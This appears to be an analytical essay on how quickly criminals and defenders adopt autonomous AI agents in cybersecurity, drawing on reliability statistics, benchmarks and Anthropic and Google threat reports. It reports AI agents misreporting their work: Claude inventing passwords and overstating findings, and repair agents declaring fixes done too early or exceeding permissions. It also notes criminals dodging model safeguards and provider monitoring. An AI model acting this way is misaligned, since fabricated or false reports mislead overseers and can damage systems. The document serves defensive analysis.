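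Stated reasons for caution don't always show whether it comes from a real technical problem or from fear of blame. In Darktrace's survey, 74% of respondents said they were limiting AI's autonomy until its explainability improved, yet 89% said they already had good visibility into its reasoning. Some may want better explanations because the existing ones are unreliable, while others may find "explainability" easier to defend than fear of blame.

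### When waiting looks worse than acting

Fear for one's reputation can also speed up adoption. As Artinger and colleagues pointed out in 2018, a defensive decision can be risky. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some managers bought investments they thought were overvalued because everyone else was buying them, and a manager is harder to blame for a failure that many others share.

The same could happen with agents. While few hospitals use them, an official who approves one stands out, and a shutdown could end that person's career. Once most hospitals use them, an official stands out for having to explain a break-in at a hospital without one. Officials might then approve agents as uncritically as they once rejected them. Lohn expects organisations to hand over strategic decisions to AI more because they fear a rival's AI than because AI has improved. Competition among AI companies creates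 similar pressure.

### What governments and criminals have to lose

Government hackers can face worse consequences than losing a customer. A country might respond to an attack on its power grid with sanctions, a cyberattack or even bombs. Lohn thinks commanders may distrust agents because they can't see how the agents make decisions, and because AI is poor at predicting how people in another country will react. If agents became reliable enough, though, commanders might trust them with attacks that they wouldn't trust people to carry out. Fear of escalation also didn't prevent WannaCry or NotPetya, two self-spreading programs that caused damage around the world.

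Criminals have business reputations too. A ransomware gang needs its victims to believe that paying will get their files back, so an agent that destroys the files by mistake could cost the gang this payment and later ones. Hackers for hire need satisfied customers, and Lohn notes that customers must be able to find them. But a gang can drop a damaged name and start again under a new one more easily than a hospital can.

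The risk of exposure may be a stronger reason for criminals to limit their agents. A single failed attack can reveal an attacker's tools, and Lohn points out that more attacks give defenders more chances to trace the attacker. An agent that runs on a commercial model also leaves requests on the provider's servers, where the provider may notice them. A criminal can avoid this by running a model on private hardware, though that model may be less capable.

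Criminals who depend on a friendly government's tolerance can build that government's limits into their software. Some Russian groups use ransomware that stops if it finds a Russian-language keyboard on the victim's computer. An agent that chose its own targets might break such a rule, or it might apply the rule more intelligently than a keyboard check can.

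## How reliable an agent must be for attack and for defence

A criminal could probably deploy an agent sooner than a hospital even if both had the same assets, insurance and reputation, and nobody at the hospital needed permission to buy or use one. The criminal can make money with an agent that usually fails, but the hospital can't give control of its network to an agent that fails even occasionally.

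### Two hundred tries and two hundred decisions

If an agent succeeds on each try with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers who test agents call the chance of succeeding at least once in k tries "pass@k", as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%, chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries.

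A defensive agent that makes 200 decisions a day and gets 99.5% of them right has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995^200) of making at least one error a day. To have a 98% chance of getting through the day without an error, it would have to be right 99.99% of the time. An attacker's agent that fails 98% of the time has the same 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* describes an attacker who wants the largest total profit from many victims and doesn't care which of them pay. This attacker makes money whenever

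pV > c

where V is the average gain from a success and c is the cost of a try. If a try costs $10 and works 2% of the time, each success costs $500 on average, so the attack pays as long as a typical victim is worth more than that. The cost of a try has to include finding out whether it worked, which can be expensive if the agent exaggerates.

Lohn imagines a contest between a strong defensive agent that finds and fixes a million flaws and a weak offensive agent that finds only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker has a way in. If each flaw the attacker finds has a 99.9% chance of already being fixed, the attacker still has a 63% chance of finding at least one unfixed flaw. However, Lohn points out that the stronger agent might find everything the weaker one finds, so the attacker would have no way in. He also notes that a single attack may need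 several flaws in a row.

### When the tries aren't independent

Trying 200 hospitals once each can give an agent a much better chance of success than trying one hospital 200 times. Suppose the agent's success rate is 2% because it always gets into the 2% of networks that have a certain flaw and never gets into the rest. It then has a 98% chance of getting into at least one of 200 networks picked at random, but only a 2% chance of getting into a single network, however often it tries. Repeated tries therefore help a thief who will rob anybody much more than a spy who needs the files of one particular ministry.

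Failed attempts can also alert the defenders. Suppose each failure has a probability d of exposing the attacker's methods and ending the whole campaign. An attacker who can otherwise keep trying forever succeeds before that happens with probability

p/(p + (1 − p)d)

The table shows the chance of success within 200 tries for the attack that works 2% of the time.

| Chance that a failed try ends the campaign | Chance of at least one success |
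|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 17% |

Defenders who notice and act on even one failed attempt in 20 would cut the attacker's chances by more than two-thirds, but this is hard when the attacker spreads the attempts over 200 organisations that don't talk to each other. Defenders do better when the attacker has a deadline. In Lohn's examples, a crisis ends or data becomes final before the attacker gets in.

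Defenders can undo many of their own mistakes. If an agent quarantines a harmless email, for example, somebody can release it. If staff can quickly and easily reverse 95% of the agent's errors, the chance of at least one serious error in a day falls from 63% to about 5%. That still amounts to around 18 serious errors a year, and the estimate assumes that somebody notices the other errors in time to reverse them.

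An agent's errors may also come in clusters. If it mistakes one records server for an infected machine, it may make the same mistake about every similar server. The hospital would then have more days without any errors than the formula predicts, but the days with errors would be much worse.

### Downtime and the CrowdStrike update

Lohn argues that defence requires reliability because defenders have to keep their systems running. They can't constantly restart them to install security updates, and the updates mustn't slow the systems down or break them. His example is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in 2024, which crashed customers' computers, grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many other industries.

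The CrowdStrike failure involved neither an attacker nor an AI agent, but it shows how much damage a trusted security product can do. It also shows why defenders' errors may not be independent of each other. If thousands of hospitals rent an agent from the same vendor, it could make the same mistake in all of them on the same morning, and being able to reverse errors is less useful when every customer needs help at once.

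The need to stay online also limits how fast defenders can act. If staff will accept only one restart a day, an agent that writes a fix in ten minutes may have to wait until the evening to install it. Lohn suggests more "live patching", which updates a program while it runs, would help. He also expects large benefits from AI that can check whether an update will cause trouble, because defenders often install fixes much later than they need to. He is less hopeful that AI will make updates more reliable, since large companies already have teams of experts writing many of them.

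Lohn thinks attackers tolerate unreliable tools better than defenders do, because attackers don't have to keep the victim's systems running and often need only one success. Some attackers, though, have their own reasons to avoid breaking those systems.

### An espionage campaign with invented passwords

The best-documented example of this tolerance is a campaign from late 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's model Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, which got into a handful of its targets.

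Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work in the attack. It also made mistakes that would be unacceptable in a hospital's security system. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its claims, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

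The mistakes slowed the attackers but didn't stop the campaign. An invented password does little harm to an attacker, who can try it and find that it doesn't work. But if a defensive agent invents evidence of a break-in and acts on it, a hospital may lose a working server.

The attackers also supervised their agent more than the term "autonomous attack" implies. According to Anthropic, people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign, including to approve the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen logins to gain further access, and the final choice of what to steal. In one example, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of the AI's work. This supervision was light, but the attackers used it at the steps where a mistake could expose them or waste the whole effort.

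The case is limited evidence about careless actors. The group worked for a state and had more resources than most criminals. Anthropic can only see how people use its own models, so it can't tell how common such campaigns are. It also caught this campaign, partly because the attack went on for so long, and banned the accounts.

### Average success and consistency in 2026

An attacker who can retry needs to know how often an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts, while a defender needs to know how often it succeeds in all of them. Most tests of agents report an average success rate rather than either of these, but several groups measured both in 2026.

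Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 office tasks, such as processing refunds, updating insurance claims and giving staff access to software. Each agent tried each task 20 times. A try counted as a success only if it left the company's records in the right state with no unwanted changes. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports similar figures for eight tries at auditing tasks.

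| Test and model | Tries per task | Average success | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks, Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Office tasks, Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| Auditing, Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 87% | 44% |

Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Qwen could complete about nine in ten tasks for someone who needs only one success and can recognise it, but only about one in nine for someone who needs it to work every time. Claude Opus 5, the most consistent model that Li and colleagues highlight, had an average success rate of 66.5% and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 tries.

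These figures also show that an agent's attempts at the same task are not independent. If Claude Opus 5.5 had a separate 69% chance of success on each auditing attempt, it would succeed at least once in eight tries on almost every task, and all eight times on only 5% of tasks. The actual figures were 87% and 44%. The model tends to get the same tasks right repeatedly and to keep failing at others. This helps defenders, who can test an agent and give it only the tasks it always gets right, but hurts an attacker stuck on one difficult target, because more tries add little.

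The gap is smaller on easier tasks. *GRADUS* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 90% of customer-service tasks on average and at 82% on all three tries. In a test of engineering software, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found that the most consistent agent, using Claude Opus 5, had a 78.8% probability of succeeding three times out of three. These rates are far below what the hospital's 200 daily decisions would require, although many of those decisions would be simpler than writing engineering software.

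The most detailed attempt to separate reliability from average success is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and ran each task five times. One of their twelve measures scores how consistent an agent's results are:

consistency = the average over all tasks of (2s − 1)²

where s is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. Imagine two agents that both succeed 60% of the time. One always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks and always fails at the rest, so it scores 1. The other has a 60% chance at every task, so it scores 0.04. A hospital could work around the failures of the consistent agent, but it could never tell when the other one would fail.

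Other measures cover whether an agent copes with technical faults and reworded instructions, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do. Over those two years, the models became much more capable, but their overall reliability improved only a little. It rose moderately on customer-service tasks and barely at all on a test of general research tasks. Agents coped well with broken tools, but some still had trouble with reworded instructions. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was more accurate.

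If this pattern holds, the chance of harm may fall more slowly than in the timing example, where it halved every six months and the poorer firm started 13.9 months before the solvent one. If the chance took a year to halve, the lag would double to almost 28 months. But Rabanser and colleagues didn't measure how quickly serious accidents become rarer, so their results only suggest that six months may be optimistic. They also used just two sets of tasks and left out deliberate attacks on the agent, which a security agent is likely to face.

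Rabanser and colleagues also argue that how reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person or the agent makes the final decision. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable on its own. This gives responsible firms a technical reason to keep requiring human approval, separate from the fear of blame.

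### Repairs that didn't last

Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a defender's job in *Incident-Arena*. They broke business software in 20 ways while it was serving simulated users, and gave agents an hour to repair it. To succeed, an agent had to restore the service, make a repair that survived a restart or a repeat of the original trigger, and stay within its permissions. The best setup succeeded 64.3% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test, averaged 59% across its settings.

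Agents carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 runs, but only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of the failures, the agent declared the job finished before the system was healthy again. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, often by continuing to change settings after it had fixed the problem. Letting the models think for longer, by moving from the lowest setting to the highest, raised the success rate only from 39% to 44% and more than doubled the cost.

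These results also suggest that attackers can tell more easily than defenders whether an agent has succeeded. A thief usually knows whether an agent has got in, because the thief can check whether the stolen login works. A defender may believe the agent's report that a system is fixed and discover the next day that it isn't. Li and colleagues likewise found that many failed tries ended normally after the agent had taken valid actions, so nothing obvious marked them as failures. Being able to retry easily is much less useful to a defender who can't tell which try succeeded.

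People are still much better at some of this work. Fu and colleagues cite a separate test in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. Their own test has only 20 tasks, 13 of which use the same application, and nobody was attacking the software while the agents repaired it.

### Agents attacking and defending in the same contest

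The main experiment that counts against an attacker's advantage comes from *Cybersecurity AI*, in which Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) entered AI teams in 23 contests on the training platform Hack The Box. In each 15-minute contest, two teams received identical computers with security flaws, and each team had one agent defend its own computer while another attacked the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

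Two teams competed in each of 23 contests, giving 46 results for attack and 46 for defence. Defence did better than attack under some definitions of a successful defence but not under others.

| Result | Teams (of 46) | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent got into the opponent's computer | 13 | 28.3% | 17% to 43% |
| Defending agent fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40% to 68% |
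| Fixed a flaw and kept all services available | 11 | 23.9% | 14% to 38% |
| Fixed a flaw, kept all services available and had no intruder | 7 | 15.2% | 8% to 28% |

When fixing a flaw was enough to count as success, defence succeeded almost twice as often as attack, a statistically significant difference. When services also had to stay available, the defenders' success rate fell by more than half, to slightly below the attackers'. Of the 25 teams that fixed something, 14 lost availability at some point. Defending agents often made services unavailable by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote logins.

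Downtime also decided eight of the 11 contests that had a winner (the other 12 were draws). In those eight, neither team captured any of the files that earned points for attacking, so the team that lost fewer points for unavailable services won.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that attack and defence were about equally hard under the stricter definitions, and that nobody should assume AI favours attackers. The results cast doubt on the idea that agents are naturally better at attacking, but they are too few to show that the two sides are equal. When services had to stay available, the true difference could have been anywhere from a 22-percentage-point advantage for attackers to a 14-point advantage for defenders.

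The rates also measure different things. A defending agent got credit for fixing one flaw even if it left others open. Under the strictest definition, it also got credit when the opposing agent failed to find a way in. The defenders started with full control of their computers, while the attackers started with only an address.

The agents weren't fully autonomous either. People had to steer some attacking agents away from a tool they couldn't use properly and redirect defending agents that were working on the wrong thing. Two of the seven researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper ends by recommending that software to defenders. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the study. Hack The Box closed this type of contest in June 2025, so a repeat would need a different platform as well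 as newer models.

A contest like this can't show what happens when attackers choose their victims, because each attacking agent had one target and 15 minutes. A criminal whose agent had a 28.3% chance against each of ten unrelated companies would have a 96% chance of getting into at least one. The criminal could therefore make a good living even if the two sides were evenly matched in every contest.

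The contest also left out most of what slows real defenders down. The defending agents could install a fix as soon as they had one, without testing it for weeks or asking anyone's permission. They lost a few points for breaking a service, so they had much less reason for caution than a hospital has. The attackers had no reason to hide and faced no punishment if noticed. The experiment therefore measures how well one model did two jobs in 2025, not which side would dare to deploy it first.

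### When attackers need reliability

Some crimes, such as copying a customer database, need the attacker to get in only once, but others require staying inside a network for weeks. Lohn notes that if defenders keep finding and removing an intruder, the intruder has to succeed repeatedly.

Small risks add up for a hidden intruder as they do for the hospital. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions inside a network, and each has a 0.5% chance of setting off an alarm that somebody investigates. The agent has a 37% chance of completing all 200 unnoticed, the same as the hospital's chance of a day without errors. An agent that invents facts or keeps changing things after it has finished, as the repair agents did, would be a poor choice for this work. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI systems still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer tasks. Later results from Li and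 colleagues are consistent with this, since most of the failures they recorded came from agents that didn't recover from a failed step or lookup.

The usual reply is that crude tools, such as phishing kits, have often been profitable. Lohn adds that attackers already send deceptive emails to huge numbers of people and release self-spreading programs that try to infect every computer they reach and fail on many. These methods work because attackers lose almost nothing when an attempt fails and don't need any particular victim.

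That reply is convincing for mass theft and fraud, but much less so for espionage or a long extortion attempt. It also doesn't show that criminals will choose autonomous agents, since a phishing kit is cheap, predictable and already works. Hitting targets indiscriminately can be a problem even in crude attacks. Lohn points out that investigators sometimes discover a campaign only because its malware spread to computers its makers didn't intend to hit. A more reliable agent could pick its targets and leave fewer traces, so some attackers have a good reason to wait for one.

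## How far criminals have adopted agents

Researchers who studied criminal forums up to the end of 2025 found almost no sign of criminals letting agents run unsupervised. In theory, criminals should have been among the first to do so, because they rarely bear the consequences of the harm they do and can profit from an agent that usually fails. During 2026, however, Google and Anthropic described several thieves who had handed most of the work of a break-in to agents.

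### Criminal forums before 2026

The strongest evidence of slow adoption comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026). The researchers searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads with AI-related keywords that started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Two of them studied about 3,200 of these threads by hand, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions.

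Of the 3,200 threads, 600 were a random sample. The rest were all 2,603 threads that an AI model had labelled as being about AI-assisted coding. These made up less than 3% of the full collection, and about a fifth of them turned out to be irrelevant.

Most people who found coding assistants useful already knew how to program. Instead of searching the web, they used AI to fix errors and write routine code, often for lawful jobs or hobbies. Beginners gained little from AI because they couldn't tell when the code was wrong and could already download ready-made criminal scripts. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw.

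They found even less about agents. Almost nobody discussed using them for the everyday work of cybercrime, such as setting up servers, managing hijacked computers or turning stolen goods into cash, and nobody seemed to be selling agents for these jobs. Forum members usually sell or share whatever works, so the researchers would have expected at least some guides by then.

AI caught on in a few trades that were already heavily automated, including spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams. Even there, people stayed closely involved. Spammers rewrote the AI's text to keep search engines from demoting their sites, and fraudsters slowed their bots down to make them look human.

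Actors who are careless about other people can still have selfish reasons to wait before using AI. Some forum users distrusted it for much the same reasons a company might. One refused to let it change code unsupervised, fearing both mistakes and a large bill. Another hesitated to launch an attack without knowing how well it would work, and neither mentioned harm to strangers.

Safety training also hindered criminals. From late 2024, users complained that tricks for getting round a model's safeguards rarely worked for more than a week. To avoid refusals, many turned to models they could run privately, which don't change once downloaded but were slower and less capable at the time.

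### Why new technology spreads slowly among criminals

Hughes and colleagues compare cybercriminals to the founders of technology start-ups, but with worse prospects. Criminals have no outside investors to pay for experiments and no institutions to support a promising idea until it makes money. Information about what works spreads poorly, the police arrest some of the people involved, and legitimate companies hire many of the most skilled. Most criminals therefore adapt technology that others have invented and tested.

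The researchers use Anderson and colleagues' six-stage model of how a criminal use of technology grows. The right-hand column of this table shows how the model applies to agents.

| Stage | What it means | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Something makes the new crime possible | Capable models and free agent software exist |
| Barriers to entry | Beginners lack a skill or resource | Users must catch the AI's mistakes and get past its safeguards |
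| Pathways to scale | Criminals look for ways to grow beyond experiments | They could rent agents out, but forums showed no such market by the end of 2025 |
| Bottlenecks | Some part of the work limits growth | Cashing out and administration still take people's time |
| Weak defence | Growth continues only if defenders are absent or ineffective | AI companies can close accounts |
| Saturation | Too many criminals compete for the same victims or resources | Some romance scammers say they already lose victims to chatbots |

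Bottlenecks elsewhere in the work help explain why a powerful tool may change little. Suppose breaking in takes up 20% of a gang's working time and an agent makes it ten times faster. The gang can then handle only about 22% more victims, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. If agents sped up 70% of the work by the same factor, the gang could handle 2.7 times as many victims as before.

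The earlier timing example, in which the criminal starts using an agent on the first day, also left out cheaper alternatives. Suppose a ready-made script brings in $1,000 a week and costs $50 to run, while an agent brings in $1,200 but costs $400 in model fees. The criminal makes $950 with the script and $800 with the agent, so keeps the script. If the criminal can buy a stolen account for $50 a week instead of paying the fees, the agent makes $1,150, which is more than the script. These figures are invented, but stolen accounts became important in 2026.

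### Google's four reports in 2026

The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which covered the last quarter of 2025, described growing interest in agents among criminals, state-backed groups and political activists. It also described one tool on sale that supposedly created agents. Google had not yet seen evidence of anyone using such capabilities in real attacks.

The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described criminals who planned to attack many organisations at once through a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google was highly confident that they had used AI to find and exploit the flaw, partly because their code included an invented severity score. It alerted the maker and may have prevented the attack. The criminals had used AI to develop code to exploit the flaw, rather than letting an agent carry out the attack. The clearest case of agent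 use in that edition involved a suspected Chinese state-linked group, which used agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company.

By September, Google had also found a criminal case. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that an attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used a team of agents to collect thousands of login details in under six hours. According to ITPro, the attacker needed only a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run the campaign. The agents fixed some of their own technical problems without an operator. However, eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) notes that Google had not yet seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish.

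Google reported a fully automated attack ten weeks later. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that studied newly released security fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired, and attacked websites through those flaws. It targeted French media, entertainment and education sites, and no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. People still had to build the system and give it access to AI models.

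Google didn't say whether the hackers were criminals or worked for a state. The investigators also found a script that removed other attackers' hidden access to the same machines. Criminals competing over victims would have reason to do this, but spies might also want a machine to themselves. The case therefore can't yet count as an example of criminals adopting agents.

The attack left obvious traces, as expected from people who care more about speed than staying hidden. Otto describes another sign that attackers tolerate failure. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them.

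Google also counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. This is consistent with AI speeding attackers up, but the count doesn't separate criminals from states or show how many of the flaws AI found.

Google has a commercial interest in warning about autonomous attacks. Its November announcement, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), combines such a warning with an advertisement for its own defensive product. Google also tends to present each report as a turning point. A year earlier, it had already declared a "new operational phase of AI abuse" in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). The specific observations in its reports are more useful than these labels, and they did change during 2026, from no agents in real attacks to several.

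### Criminals and spies in Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack rather than only answering questions.

Some of these attackers were state-backed spies, who aren't careless in the economic sense because their superiors may have to answer for what they do. The espionage cases therefore need separating from the rest.

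| Attacker | Aim | Outcome | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters gang | Money | Stole login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours | Agents did nearly all the work |
| Russian-speaking thief | Money | Attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days | Set the targets, while some agents attacked unsupervised |
| French-speaking activist | Politics | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets | One person managed a team of agents |
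| Russian espionage group | Intelligence | Targeted more than 20 organisations | People chose each target |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Intelligence | Targeted about 50 organisations | People took part in break-ins, while research and data collection ran unattended |

Anthropic puts the two thieves and the activist at the most autonomous end of its range. Their agents worked on several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision. The Russian spies kept more control over targets, though some of their agents renewed stolen access on a schedule without human involvement. This pattern supports the claim that people who are less accountable supervise their agents less. But these are only a few cases, and spies have another reason to supervise closely, since they need to stay hidden for longer.

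ShinyHunters is known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. One suspected affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another attack, the thieves went from one stolen login to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The operators often didn't understand the networks they were attacking. They gave the AI a general goal, such as finding customer data, and let it work out the details.

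Criminals generally still made the decisions that mattered most to them, choosing the targets, checking the results and working out how to make money from what they had stolen. More autonomy didn't always mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

The agents didn't always get what their operators wanted. The Russian-speaking thief tried to access a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed.

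Several attackers also avoided paying for their agents by running them with stolen access keys, which let a program use an AI model at the key owner's expense. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. ShinyHunters affiliates took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Stolen keys also make attackers harder to trace, because the requests appear to come from the keys' owners.

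### Why the forums and the companies give different pictures

The two kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. Hughes and colleagues stopped collecting threads in December 2025, the month Anthropic's new cases begin. They wrote that a major innovation might still break through in 2026. Like Hughes and colleagues, Google reported in February that criminals' interest in agents exceeded their actual use of them in late 2025.

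Anthropic had already described two exceptions in 2025, the extortion case in August and the espionage campaign in November. Google mainly sees misuse of its own model, Gemini, and break-ins that its consultants and researchers investigate. Like Anthropic, it sees little of what criminals do with models they run on their own hardware, so both companies may miss the attackers who hide best.

Anyone can join the forums in the study, so they show what ordinary offenders discuss in public. A successful gang has little reason to explain its methods there, so the study could miss it. The sample was large enough to pick up even rare discussion of criminal agents. If one thread in 1,000 had been about them, a person reading 20,000 typical threads would have come across about 20.

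Criminals may be using a tool successfully even when they rarely discuss it on forums. Threads about writing articles with AI peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues suspect that people stopped asking because they had learned how to do it. This explanation is less convincing for agents, which never had an early burst of practical discussion.

The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it publishes the most notable and novel misuse it has found, rather than typical cases. Even if most of the published operations relied on agents, most criminals may not. In a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said that defenders can assume all attackers use AI "in some capacity". That is a sensible assumption for planning a defence, but it includes fraudsters who only use a chatbot to translate emails.

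Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies gain from presenting small experiments as a major trend. Anthropic's incentives are more mixed. Reports of Claude robbing people embarrass the company, which sells Claude, but they also support its warnings about the dangers of AI. The cases are good evidence that some criminals have given agents a great deal of freedom, but very weak evidence of how many have done so, since neither company gives the total number of criminals it observed or the share who used agents.

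### Worms, botnets and exploit kits

Criminals and vandals were releasing programs they couldn't supervise long before language models existed. In January 2003, the worm SQL Slammer infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes and disrupted cash machines. Nobody ever identified its author. A worm only repeats the steps its author wrote, whereas an agent can change its approach when something fails. But a worm still picks each victim without its author's approval, so the slow adoption of agents is unlikely to mean that criminals in general are reluctant to give up control.

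Older tools usually spread over many years from a few skilled builders to many less skilled users. Hughes and colleagues trace this back to the 1980s, when small groups of enthusiasts wrote their own tools and beginners later borrowed them without understanding how they worked. Because the tools were hard to use, some people made money by helping buyers, and sellers eventually found it more profitable to rent out the tools as a complete service.

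Criminals rented exploit kits, which try to infect visitors to a website through known software flaws. The Blackhole kit, which appeared in 2010, became one of the most popular, but its use collapsed after Russian police arrested its author in 2013. Botnets, or networks of hijacked devices, could spread faster when their code became public. Three young Americans built the Mirai botnet in 2016, and after one of them published the code, other people were running their own versions within weeks.

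Hughes and colleagues describe an earlier study of 212 services that sold access to language models for malicious use. Between them, the services relied on only eight underlying systems. The makers of one well-known product admitted that it was just an unrestricted version of ChatGPT, which anyone could reproduce.

Criminals who use agents don't have to wait for other criminals to build the tools and rent them out, as they did with exploit kits. AI companies develop the models, and programmers publish free software, meant to help security testers, that runs them as agents. Anthropic found several groups using one such public tool, PentAGI, or something based on it.

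This helps explain how quickly the methods spread in 2026. Anthropic says that the method it documented in the November 2025 espionage campaign had reached every class of attacker it investigated by September 2026. That took ten months, whereas cybercrime took many years to become a rental business. At least some criminals, activists and spies had therefore adopted the method, but this doesn't mean it was common in any of these groups.

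Criminals who use commercial models also depend on the companies that provide them. Anthropic can close an account and stop the agents that rely on it, whereas anyone with a copy of the Mirai malware can keep running it. Stolen keys give criminals access only until the owner or the company notices. A capable model on private hardware would remove this dependence, which is one reason criminal adoption could speed up as downloadable models improve.

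### Which criminals moved early

Most early adopters were thieves who already had a working business. The ShinyHunters affiliates knew how to sell stolen data and extort companies before they had agents, so breaking in faster gave them more data to sell. Beginners on the forums had no such business. The model's bottleneck stage predicts this difference, because an agent is worth more to a gang that can already turn stolen data into money.

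Criminals used agents for tasks that take many attempts and have results that are easy to check, such as finding exposed logins, testing whether they work and copying data. An unreliable agent should be most useful for tasks like these. Fraudsters on the forums also used AI, but mainly to write text and make pictures, and much of that work still needed human attention.

The boldest criminals left agents alone for hours or days during a break-in. By September 2026, their agents had less supervision than Claude had in the 2025 espionage campaign. The criminals still gave the orders, and a person usually decided whom to rob and what to do with the proceeds. Criminals were quicker to stop approving agents' actions during an attack than to hand over these decisions.

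The evidence, which ends in December 2025, still suggests slow adoption among the much larger number of ordinary offenders. If agents follow the path of earlier criminal tools, they will become widespread once somebody rents them out cheaply with instructions and customer support. There was no sign of such a market on the forums in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic found a busy trade in stolen access to AI models, which is one of the things a rental business would need.

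## How far defenders have adopted agents

Some defenders began using agents before most criminals did. In 2024, Google's agent Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that human reviewers had missed. Developers fixed it before releasing the affected code. Murphy and Stone cite this as an example of what a "leading-edge" organisation can do. In August 2025, Anthropic published its first case of a criminal using an agent for large-scale extortion.

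Few defenders resemble Google, though. A large software maker or AI company can run the strongest models on its own code and write the fixes itself. A bank or a big hospital has a security team that mostly installs other companies' fixes and responds to attacks. A small clinic may have no security staff.

### Early access and record numbers of fixes

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. It gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model withheld from the public, so they could search important software for flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reports what it finds to each project's maintainers.

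Microsoft, one of the Glasswing partners, has since released fixes in unprecedented numbers. It fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Its previous record for a full year was 1,261, in 2020. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports another 1,093 fixes in November, which brought the year's total above 5,100. A year earlier, Microsoft had averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI for the increase, but how much of it came from Mythos is unclear.

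These companies are well ahead of the typical criminal on the first two meanings of "faster", starting early and giving AI a large share of the work. They can also let AI search for flaws with little supervision, because a false alarm wastes somebody's time but doesn't shut anything down. Designers of research prototypes likewise allowed more autonomy when mistakes did little harm.

The head start only helps if fixes reach users before attackers get models of similar strength. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the strongest ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten, according to a report by the credit-rating firm Moody's described in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). By early November, Glasswing had been running for almost seven months.

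### From 37,966 findings to 629 patches

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November it stood as follows.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
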